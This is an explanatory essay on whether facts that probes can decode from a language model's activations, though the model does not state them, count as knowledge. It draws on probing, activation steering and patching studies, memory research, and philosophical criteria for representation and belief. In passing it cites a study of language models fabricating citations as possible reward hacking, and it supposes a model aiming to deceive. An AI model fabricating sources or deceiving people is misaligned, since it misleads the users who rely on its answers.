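# Whether Information a Language Model Holds but Does Not Use Counts as Knowledge

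## What the tests measure and why their answers differ

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training on huge amounts of writing sets the numbers inside it, and afterwards it can answer many factual questions. Researchers often say that the model "knows" facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The word draws little objection when the model answers correctly, but it becomes contestable when the model answers wrongly and researchers can still find the right answer inside it.

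Suppose a user asks a model which city was the capital of Brazil immediately before Brasília, and the model answers "Salvador". The correct answer is Rio de Janeiro, which replaced Salvador in 1763 and was the capital until 1960. Researchers then test the model in three other ways. When they ask again with a list of four cities, the model picks Rio. When they start afresh and let the model write out its reasoning first, it writes that the government moved from Rio to Brasília in 1960 and answers "Rio de Janeiro". Finally, they record the model's internal numbers while it processes the question followed by each candidate city, and feed those numbers to a small classifier they trained on other questions. The classifier scores Rio above Salvador.

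Three of the four tests suggest that the model knew the answer, but their results cannot simply be added up, because each test measures something different. The plain question tests whether the model ranks the right answer above every other continuation. The multiple-choice version supplies the right answer and tests whether the model ranks it above only three others. The reasoning test allows the model to work from extra text that it has written. The classifier's success means that the model's internal numbers differ between right and wrong answers in a way that a separate program can learn to detect.

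### From text to a probability

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses the example of a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers per token.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each adds something to it, so that, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, the list after layer ℓ is

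h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The list after layer 20 is therefore the original list plus everything the first 20 layers added to it. From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text.

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the first tokens of "Salvador" and "Rio" get scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the probabilities of all other tokens are negligible. Then e^2.0 is about 7.4 and e^1.5 is about 4.5, which gives Salvador 62% and Rio 38%. A system that always takes the most likely token prints "Salvador" every time. If the system instead samples tokens according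 to their probabilities, it prints "Rio" in about 38 runs out of 100. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text and the computation runs again to produce the next one.

A model that gives a single wrong answer may thus have come close to giving the right one. Every activation also depends on the text so far. When researchers add a list of cities, "Rio de Janeiro" becomes part of the input, and attention can draw on it directly. When the model writes "the government moved in 1960", those words become input too, and later tokens can build on them. Both kinds of help change the activations, so a correct answer with help does not establish that the right answer was present in the run that failed.

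### Reading the activations

The classifier in the invented case is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, in which researchers run a model, collect its activations, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them. Training the probe does not change the model.

*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how facts pass from training data to a model's outputs, uses a typical probing method for factual questions. The researchers pair each question with a correct answer and, separately, with an incorrect one, run the model on both texts, and record the activation at the last token. They train one probe per layer to tell correct pairs from incorrect ones, then keep the layer whose probe does best on a separate set of questions.

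Most such probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose training produces the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −0.5. The question followed by "Rio de Janeiro" produces the activation (1.0, 0.2, 0.6), so its score is 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6. The question followed by "Salvador" produces (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), so its score is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.6. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts each score z into a probability of being correct, which is 0.83 for Rio and 0.35 for Salvador.

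The model's output gave Salvador a higher score than Rio, while the probe of the same model scored Rio higher. These results don't contradict each other, because the two scores are computed differently. The output score comes from the last layer, through weights the model learned by predicting text. The probe reads an earlier layer as the model processes a text that already contains the candidate answer, and its weights are learned from examples that the researchers labelled right or wrong. If the difference between true and false answers shows up in the activations but has little influence on the choice of the next word, a probe can detect that difference even when the output score doesn't reflect it.

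Researchers often summarise how well a probe does over many questions by reporting its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect probe would achieve 1. For example, if two correct answers score 1.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score −0.6 and 0.9, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. These pairs can mix questions, so a correct answer about Brazil may be compared with an incorrect one about chemistry. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe picks the right answer to each question, which has to be tested by comparing only the candidate answers to that question.

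A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the model's activations. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model and for a different task, so its success leaves open whether the model relies on the same information when it produces an answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, but nothing more about the model's predictions.

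### Changing the activations

Here, a model uses information if that information has a causal effect on its output in the task at hand. To test for this, researchers have to perform an intervention, which means altering one of the model's internal states and observing what happens to the output.

Steering is the simpler kind. While the model runs, researchers add a chosen list of numbers v, scaled by a strength α, to an activation:

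new h = h + αv

The model's parameters stay fixed, and the remaining layers process the altered activation. Barez and colleagues explain that one common way to obtain v is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour, then subtract the average over texts that do not. Another is to use the weights of a trained linear probe.

The small example shows why this second choice is a real test. Adding half of each probe weight, (1, −0.5, 0.25), to the Salvador activation raises the probe's score from −0.6 to about 2.0, so the probe now classes "Salvador" as correct. Arithmetic guarantees this change in any model, but the effect on the model's output depends on what the later layers compute from the changed numbers. They may respond strongly to that direction or hardly at all. Barez and colleagues caution that even if the output shifts, the added numbers may have disturbed several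 things at once, so the result is evidence of causal influence but does not explain how the model normally arrives at its answer.

Activation patching replaces activations, whereas steering adds to them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the activations at one place with the saved ones, and check how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift suggests that the model handles information about the landmark at that place. Researchers then repeat the procedure at other places. Some replace the activations with computed values instead, such as zeros or an average over many texts.

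What a copying test measures also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a run that works into a run that fails tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results when two parts of a model can each supply the answer. Repairing either part would then fix a failing run, but spoiling one part of a working run changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer.

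In the Brazilian case, researchers might copy activations from the run in which the model reasoned its way to Rio into the run in which it answered without reasoning first. If the model then answers "Rio", this shows that its later layers can turn such activations into the right answer. But because the researchers put the activations there, the result doesn't show whether the direct run already held the answer in some other form.

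### Three readings of "usable"

Counting information as knowledge only if it is usable does not fully settle the question. Belinkov observes that work on probes often uses words such as "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely, and "usable" has at least three meanings that bear on the Brazilian case.

Saying that a model knows a fact can mean that it uses the information now. The relevant test is to ask the model directly, but a wrong answer does not show that the information went unused. Suppose the correct answer is Rio, and the information raises its probability from 5% to 38%. That is a considerable effect, but the model may still give a different answer because another city is more probable. A correct answer does not prove use either, since the model can reach it for an unrelated reason. Only an intervention that targets the information can separate these possibilities,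 and its result applies to the task tested, not to every task in which the fact might matter.

It can also mean that the model could use the information with help. Researchers call such help elicitation, and it includes rewording the question, listing options, allowing time to reason, and further training. But the help can add information. A multiple-choice list of four cities contains the answer, and further training may teach the model a fact it lacked. Reasoning is less suspect because the model produces the text itself, but the model may derive an answer it did not already hold, as a person who has never multiplied 17 by 24 can work out the result on paper.

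The remaining meaning is that an outsider could use the information. Researchers who want to know the former capital of Brazil could read the answer from a probe and ignore the model's output, or they could intervene to push the model towards the better answer. A probe bypasses the rest of the model, but an intervention has to work through it, so a probe may succeed on activations that no known intervention can exploit.

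### What the word "know" could require

Philosophers distinguish propositional knowledge, which is knowing that a statement is true, from knowing how to do something. Ana may know that Rio was the capital before Brasília, and she may know how to swim. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "knowledge-how" to Gilbert Ryle and sets out five standard definitions of propositional knowledge. Four of them require that the knower believe the statement. This condition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear which of the model's states should count as a belief. In the Brazilian case, the printed answer and the probe's reading could each count as the model's belief, but they conflict. The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge also allows two descriptions of the failure. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but lack the ability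 to produce it on request.

Researchers usually avoid such difficulties with an operational definition, which defines a term by the test used to decide whether it applies. In one example, which Fierro and colleagues take from earlier work by Petroni and others, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". The model in the Brazilian case does not know the answer by that standard but does by a multiple-choice standard. Neither result shows whether the chosen test captures what people mean by "know".

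There are four competing views on whether such information counts as knowledge. Some researchers count information encoded in a model as knowledge whether or not ordinary questions bring it out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) similarly uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where some internal function ranks answers more accurately than any external one. Others hold that a model knows only what it uses, so a decodable fact with no effect on the output does not count. A third view treats knowledge as the ability to answer and act correctly across a suitable range of situations, regardless of the model's activations. Finally, some would not apply the word "know" to language models at all, or would do so only with a qualification that states what the researchers measured.

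The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge" and partly about facts about the model. The probe may have scored Rio above Salvador because the activations mark Rio as the right answer. Or it may have learned from its training examples that famous cities are usually right, and detected only Rio's fame. A second factual question is what an intervention would do. If researchers push the activations along the probe's direction and the model still prints "Salvador", someone who equates knowledge with encoding can still credit the model with the fact, but someone who requires use has no grounds to.

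## The view that information encoded in a model is knowledge

On this view, a model knows a fact if the fact is encoded in it, meaning that a specified test detects the fact there, even if the model doesn't give it in answer to an ordinary question. People already talk about each other's knowledge this way. Ana still knows which city was Brazil's capital before Brasília when she is asleep, or when she is so nervous in an exam that she wrongly writes "Salvador". Her answer is evidence of what she knows, but sometimes poor evidence.

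What a language model prints depends partly on settings outside the network, which is another reason to separate knowing from answering. In the Brazilian case, the same network always prints "Salvador" if the system takes the most likely token, but sometimes prints "Rio" if the system samples. If printing the right answer were the test of knowledge, an engineer could add or remove knowledge just by changing how the system picks tokens.

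There is also a practical reason to count encoded information as knowledge. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, points out that information a model stores but does not express could surface unexpectedly, which matters if the information is sensitive. Anyone worried about that has to find out what the model encodes, because its usual answers only partly reveal it.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

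Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, provided early evidence that a model can encode a right answer and still give a wrong one. Using four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, they first tested where in a response a probe should read. Earlier probes usually read the last token, but Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model, on trivia questions, reading the activation there instead of at the last token raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

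Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times, with random sampling, and selected the answer the probe scored highest. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried. The gain was small on questions the model already mostly got right. It reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, or gave the two about equally often. A selection method can raise accuracy on such questions much more than it can lower it, but the probe still had to score the right answer above the wrong ones. They offer the procedure as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to fix errors.

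Their probes, when trained on one dataset, rarely did better on another than a simple measure based on the model's output scores, unless the two tasks called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that a truthfulness probe built on the same method scored an AUROC of 0.434 on fabricated citations, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained on citations did detect the fabricated ones. These results mean that the evidence for an encoded answer usually comes from a probe trained on similar questions. They don't refute the encoding view, which requires facts to be encoded but doesn't require a single signal that marks every truth.

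Even if a probe correctly labels single answers as right or wrong, the model may not know the right answer. The probe may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and *Inside-Out* notes that knowing an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. This is another reason to compare only the candidate answers to a single question.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking

Gekhman and colleagues built their definition around that comparison. They wanted a procedure that a computer can carry out, which the philosophical definitions collected by Fierro and colleagues lack. They also wanted to measure what a model expresses and what it encodes in the same way, since otherwise a difference between the two might come only from using different measures. And they were dissatisfied with the common practice of scoring a single generated answer, because that answer can change with the wording of the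 question or the method of picking tokens.

The definition starts from a fact with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). Researchers collect different wordings of the question and a set of plausible answers, which here would be names of cities. Some of these are correct, including variants such as "the city of Paris", and the rest are incorrect. They also need a scoring method, which is any function that takes a question and a candidate answer and uses the model to produce a number. For one wording of the question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and compute

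K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

If there are several wordings, they average the results. A stricter measure, K\*, equals 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording, and 0 otherwise.

Take the Brazilian question again, with two correct candidates, three incorrect ones and invented scores.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
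|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | yes | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Rio | yes | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Salvador | no | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| São Paulo | no | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Belo Horizonte | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

By output probability, "Rio de Janeiro" ranks above São Paulo and Belo Horizonte but below Salvador, and "Rio" ranks above only Belo Horizonte. Three of the six pairs are therefore in order, so K is 0.5. By probe score, "Rio de Janeiro" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Rio" ranks above two of them, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K\* is 0 for both methods. If the probe had given São Paulo 0.38 instead of 0.45, all six pairs would be in order, and the probe's K and K\* would both be 1.

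Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method:

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external) + Δ

Δ is a margin that rules out trivial differences. The word "every" makes the condition demanding. In the example, 0.83 against 0.5 would count only if no other external method, such as asking the model whether each candidate is correct, did better.

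### Testing three models

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to three openly available models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers left out capital cities because there are only about 200 to guess from, whereas a spouse could be any of billions of people.

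For each question, the researchers generated one answer by taking the most likely token at every step, and sampled another 1,000. A different language model marked all the answers against a reference answer, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its marks by hand. For 64% of the questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

The researchers compared three external methods with an internal one. The first external method used the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second adjusted this probability for length. For the third, they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "correct". The internal method was a linear probe trained on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly. The researchers paired each correct answer with a wrong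 one that the model gave to the same question under more random sampling. They were concerned that a probe trained on an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers would learn to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question rather than which candidate was right.

The probe's average K was higher than the best external method's for every model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, for example a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, and the paper leaves the reasons for this difference open. A smaller run with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, also gave evidence of hidden knowledge.

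Llama's gap was small because it did well when asked to check proposed answers. In all three models, checking ranked the answers better than the probability of writing them did. This supports the encoding view without relying on a probe, since a model can evidently favour the right answer when shown it and still be unlikely to write it.

One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. "B58" is also a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. When asked to check the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980. The probe ranked both correct answers highest, with 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065, so K was 1. But every score was below 0.5, so a probe that had to label each answer right or wrong would have labeled them all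 wrong.

"Volvo Buses" never appeared in Gemma's 1,000 samples. In 9% of questions across the study, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that no correct answer of any form had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking puts the one right answer first one time in six if there are five wrong candidates, but only one time in 201 if there are 200.

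Using the probe to select answers improved accuracy modestly. Taking the most likely token at each step gave the right answer to 21.2% of questions, averaged over the three models. Selecting the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and selecting the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to the pool wherever it was missing, the probe's top-scored answer was right 32.0% of the time. So in many cases the probe could identify a correct answer that the model had not produced when sampled.

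### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists distinguished between storing information and being able to retrieve it long before language models existed. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is in a person's memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They analysed results from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, who listened to lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. Each list grouped its words by category, so a student might hear "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon", and the students had to remember the words but not the category names.

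Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, and the other half did so on sheets printed with the category names. On average, students given the names recalled more words from every list, although for one short list the difference could have been chance. The effect was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled 19.8 more words, about 35 instead of 16.

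Both groups heard the same words under the same conditions and differed only in the help they got during the test. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that the students without the names must have stored many words that they failed to write down. They also checked whether the names prompted lucky guesses. For one list of 24 words, students with the names wrote 3.1 more words on average than the others. If those extra words had been guesses, about 0.16 of a word would have been correct, but the actual difference was 1.7 correct words.

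*Inside-Out* compares hidden knowledge to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people cannot find a name but feel sure that they know it and would recall it with enough time (Koriat 1995). The feeling alone is weak evidence that they know the name, since someone who follows baseball closely may expect to know a player's name for that reason alone. Later recalling the name, or recognising it among others, is better evidence, and Koriat (2000) notes that either can happen after someone fails to retrieve an acquaintance's name. He also cites an experiment in which Tulving tested people three times in a row on the same list, and they produced only about half of the words on all three tests.

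The analogy works best where the model eventually gives the answer itself. For some of the questions that Orgad and colleagues studied, the model was usually wrong but gave the right answer at least once in 30 attempts. This resembles a person remembering a name on the second try, although an occasional right answer can also be a guess.

The students in Toronto and the person with a name on the tip of her tongue produce the missing word themselves, but for the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out*, the model never produced the answer in 1,000 attempts. Only the probe, which is not part of the model, picked it out. A closer human parallel would be someone who never manages to name Rio, even with hints, while a scientist with a brain scanner can tell that her brain responds differently to "Rio de Janeiro" than to other cities. Many people would hesitate to say that she knows the answer. A defender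 of the encoding view can reply that the scanner detects a trace in her brain, not the scientist's, so if anyone has the information, she does.

Tulving and Pearlstone regarded recognition tests as "only partly relevant" to their question because these tests show people the item. They wanted to show that people had stored enough to reproduce a word, so they gave only its category as a cue. The probe in *Inside-Out* is always applied to a text that contains the candidate answer, so its task is more like recognition. Its success is evidence that the activations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones when the answer is supplied, but this may take less information than producing the answer without being shown it.

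### Knowledge that depends on the scorer

Under this definition, K always depends on the scoring method as well as the model. For the Volvo question, Gemma's K was 0.25, 0.375, 0.625 or 1, depending on which of the four methods was used. A better probe would therefore raise the model's measured knowledge without any change to the model.

Gekhman and colleagues chose this feature deliberately because they needed to compare scoring methods. Their definition is also compatible with there being a fact of the matter about what the model encodes. Two thermometers can give different readings in a room that has one temperature, and a better probe may likewise detect more of what was already there. But this reply works only if the scorer adds no information. A scorer that contained an encyclopedia would give any model a K of 1, however little the model encoded. The definition therefore assumes that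 nobody has trained the scorer on the fact being tested. Even under that assumption, it remains unclear whether the probe finds the answer in the model or works it out.

The comparison is also uneven in practice. The definition requires an internal method to beat every external one, but no study can try them all, and this study reported three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, while the external methods had no such training. An external method might have ranked "BMW" lower if, for example, it discounted answers to which the model assigns high probability regardless of the question. If an external method matched the probe, the information would still be encoded in the model but would no longer count as hidden.

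### Whether the knowledge is hidden

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on types of argument it had not been trained on.

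The model's output scores also help distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, so this is a less clear case of hidden knowledge than it looks. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and found that the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. The difference was positive for invalid conclusions too, so the model always said yes. For example, if two valid conclusions have differences of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones have differences of 3 and 2, the valid ones rank higher, but the model answers yes to all four. Subtracting 3.5 from each difference makes all four answers correct.

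A single-number correction of this kind raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the scores in the same way. The probe's advantage over the output scores shrank with model size, from 0.076 AUROC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a related pattern in the Qwen3.5 models. Probes decoded answers that normal output scoring missed, and a two-parameter correction that used no correct answers recovered much of this evidence from the output scores.

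Villuri and colleagues still say that the model knows which conclusions are valid. They define knowledge by what a linear probe can predict from the activations, so they share the encoding view and dispute only how deeply the knowledge is hidden. Their explanation also doesn't transfer directly to *Inside-Out*, because K compares the scores of candidate answers to the same question, and adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged. A misplaced threshold can explain why a model always says yes, but not why the probe ranked Volvo above BMW when the output probabilities did not. The tasks also differ, since the logic task gave the model the premises, while *Inside-Out* tested facts that the model had to have stored during training.

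Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how Orgad and colleagues worked. In this setting, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many errors from the text alone. A probe's accuracy on written answers is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers first test how well the text alone predicts correctness, though this result does not rule out that the activations held relevant information.

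A probe may also fail to detect anything specific to the model it is attached to. If a second model's activations predict the first model's errors equally well, the probe may only be detecting that some questions are hard for every model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by training one classifier on a model's own activations and another on those of a different model. On questions where the models disagreed, the classifier trained on the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. This result is compatible with the encoding view for facts, but a model appears to hold much less information unique to itself than an ordinary probe's accuracy suggests.

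The probe may be detecting something other than correctness. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 models, proposes that the signal reaches a probe by two routes, one that carries information from the question and another that relies on the generated answer alone. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, go further and argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on what it learned in training, not whether the result is true. They find that when a strong learned association leads a model to a wrong answer, its activations look much like those behind a correct answer, and the usual detection methods fail. The link between "B58" and BMW looks like such an association, and the probe still ranked the right answer first. But if Cheang and colleagues are right about the general pattern, probes will offer the least support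 for crediting a model with the right answer when a strong association has led it to a wrong one.

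## The view that only information the model uses is knowledge

In climates with distinct seasons, most trees add a ring every year, so a forester can learn a tree's age by counting its rings. The rings carry information about the tree's age, but the tree doesn't know its age. People who tie knowledge to use think that researchers who use a probe are often in the same position as the forester. The probe lets them learn something from a model's activations, but that alone doesn't show that the model knows it.

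The rings affect the tree, since they hold up the trunk and the outer ones carry water. But nothing the tree does depends on the rings being a record of its age, so "use" has to mean more than having effects. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. Someone who finds her way with the map exploits its information about the streets, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses the map but not that information.

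A probe could succeed by relying on information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine this happening with a real model that other researchers had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations might preserve only the sequence of moves. A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could then work out which squares were black, even if the model did not track the board.

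### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers have tried to say what it takes for an internal state to do more than carry information. Much of this work concerns representation, not knowledge. A representation in their sense is a state that stands for something and helps to explain what the system does. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of the text:

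- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task at hand.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a given text.

She offers these as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a complete definition, and turns each into a test.

A probe supplies the test for information. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

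I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H(Z) measures how uncertain someone is about the property before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) measures how uncertain they are afterwards. If a probe predicts the property well on new examples, little uncertainty remains, so the activations must carry a good deal of information about it.

To test whether the model uses this information, researchers have to reduce it while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, then check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for plausible ways those layers might read it. She requires the intervention to make every successful probe less certain, and probes for other properties to give roughly the same predictions as before. An intervention that meets both requirements is an "ablate" intervention.

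Her test for misrepresentation uses a "modify" intervention, which pushes the probes towards a chosen value of the property instead of making them uncertain. She calls the intervention "correct" when the chosen value is the true one. If a "correct" intervention improves the output in a way that fits the property, the original activation misrepresented the text.

Suppose a model has to continue the phrase "The man with the children" with a verb, and it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. The singular verb is correct because the subject, "man", is singular. Researchers suspect that the model assigns these probabilities because its activations represent the subject as singular.

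They first train a probe on many other sentences to tell singular subjects from plural ones. The probe does well on new sentences, and for this phrase it assigns "singular" a probability of 95%. This meets the information criterion. In the formula's units, the probe's remaining uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, where 0 is certainty and 1 is an even split.

The researchers then alter the activation until the probe gives "singular" only 50%, which raises its uncertainty to 1 bit. They repeat the check with other successful probes for the same property. If the model was using the information, it should now give each of the two verbs about 50%. A different result, such as 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", would not support the hypothesis even if it made the output worse, because the verb would still be singular and only its tense would have changed.

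The even split could still be misleading. Harding points out that an intervention aimed at number might also damage the model's information about sentence structure. The split might then occur because the model no longer has information about whether "man" or "children" goes with the verb. So the researchers also need a probe for sentence structure, and its predictions must stay the same after the intervention. If the output does not change, the model may not use the information here, or the intervention may have missed the form in which the later layers read it.

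Now suppose a weaker model continues the same phrase with "are", and the probe classifies the subject as plural, perhaps because "children" comes right before the verb. The researchers push the activation towards "singular" and change nothing else. If "is" becomes more likely, the activation had misrepresented the subject, which explains the mistake. Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

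The Brazilian case fits this scheme less easily. According to the probe, the activations already mark Rio as right, so a "correct" intervention has nothing to correct. If the model has the information, the error must arise between the activation and the answer. An "ablate" intervention could still show that the model uses the information by making Rio less probable, although the model would print "Salvador" with or without it. Harding notes that it is less clear how much worse the output should get when the model was already failing.

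### Whether use belongs to a task

Under Harding's criteria, a state represents something only relative to a task. Yetman thinks this makes representations explain too little. A man's map of Toronto helps explain how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how he would get between any other two points in the city. Likewise, a model's representation of a feature should help explain what the model does on every task where the feature matters.

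Yetman therefore proposes conditions that mention no particular task. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances. Yetman holds that these conditions are together enough for representation, but doesn't claim that each is necessary.

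Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding included it because people often explain a model's failures by pointing to an incorrect internal state, but Yetman replies that success and failure depend just as much on how a system uses its representations. A driver with a perfect map will reliably get lost if he always holds it upside down. Another driver, whose map is right only about the highways, will do fine if he keeps to them. Errors in a map therefore don't by themselves explain errors in driving. However, Harding's criterion requires only that the map could be wrong about something, so these cases are less of a problem for it.

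Yetman's first objection matters more for knowledge. Someone who can tell a quizmaster that Rio was the capital before Brasília, but can't use this when asked where Brazil's government sat in 1955, knows the fact only weakly, if at all. Harding still has a good reason to fix the task, since researchers can only test one task at a time. Her results can be evidence for a claim like Yetman's if they are the same across several tasks.

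### Four standards for belief

Belief is closer to knowledge than representation is. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would make an internal state of a language model belief-like. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet more or less fully.

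Accuracy requires that most of the sentences the state marks as true are true, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a probe can be highly accurate by detecting something that only coincides with truth in the test sentences. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

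Coherence requires the markings to fit together. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it can't be both even and odd. Coherence is too weak by itself because other sets of statements, such as those true in a consistent novel, fit together as well as those true in reality. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a method by Burns and others, which relies mainly on coherence, was also unreliable on negated sentences.

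Uniformity requires the same kind of state, read in the same way, to mark truth across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is largely practical. If a model meets it, researchers can read the model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes rarely transferred between datasets, which raises the same doubt. Such results make it harder to say that the probes are reading beliefs.

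To use a state, the model must draw on it as one would draw on a belief. In a hypothetical example, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the state. In practice, it is often hard to say how the output should change, because this depends on the model's aims. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write different things.

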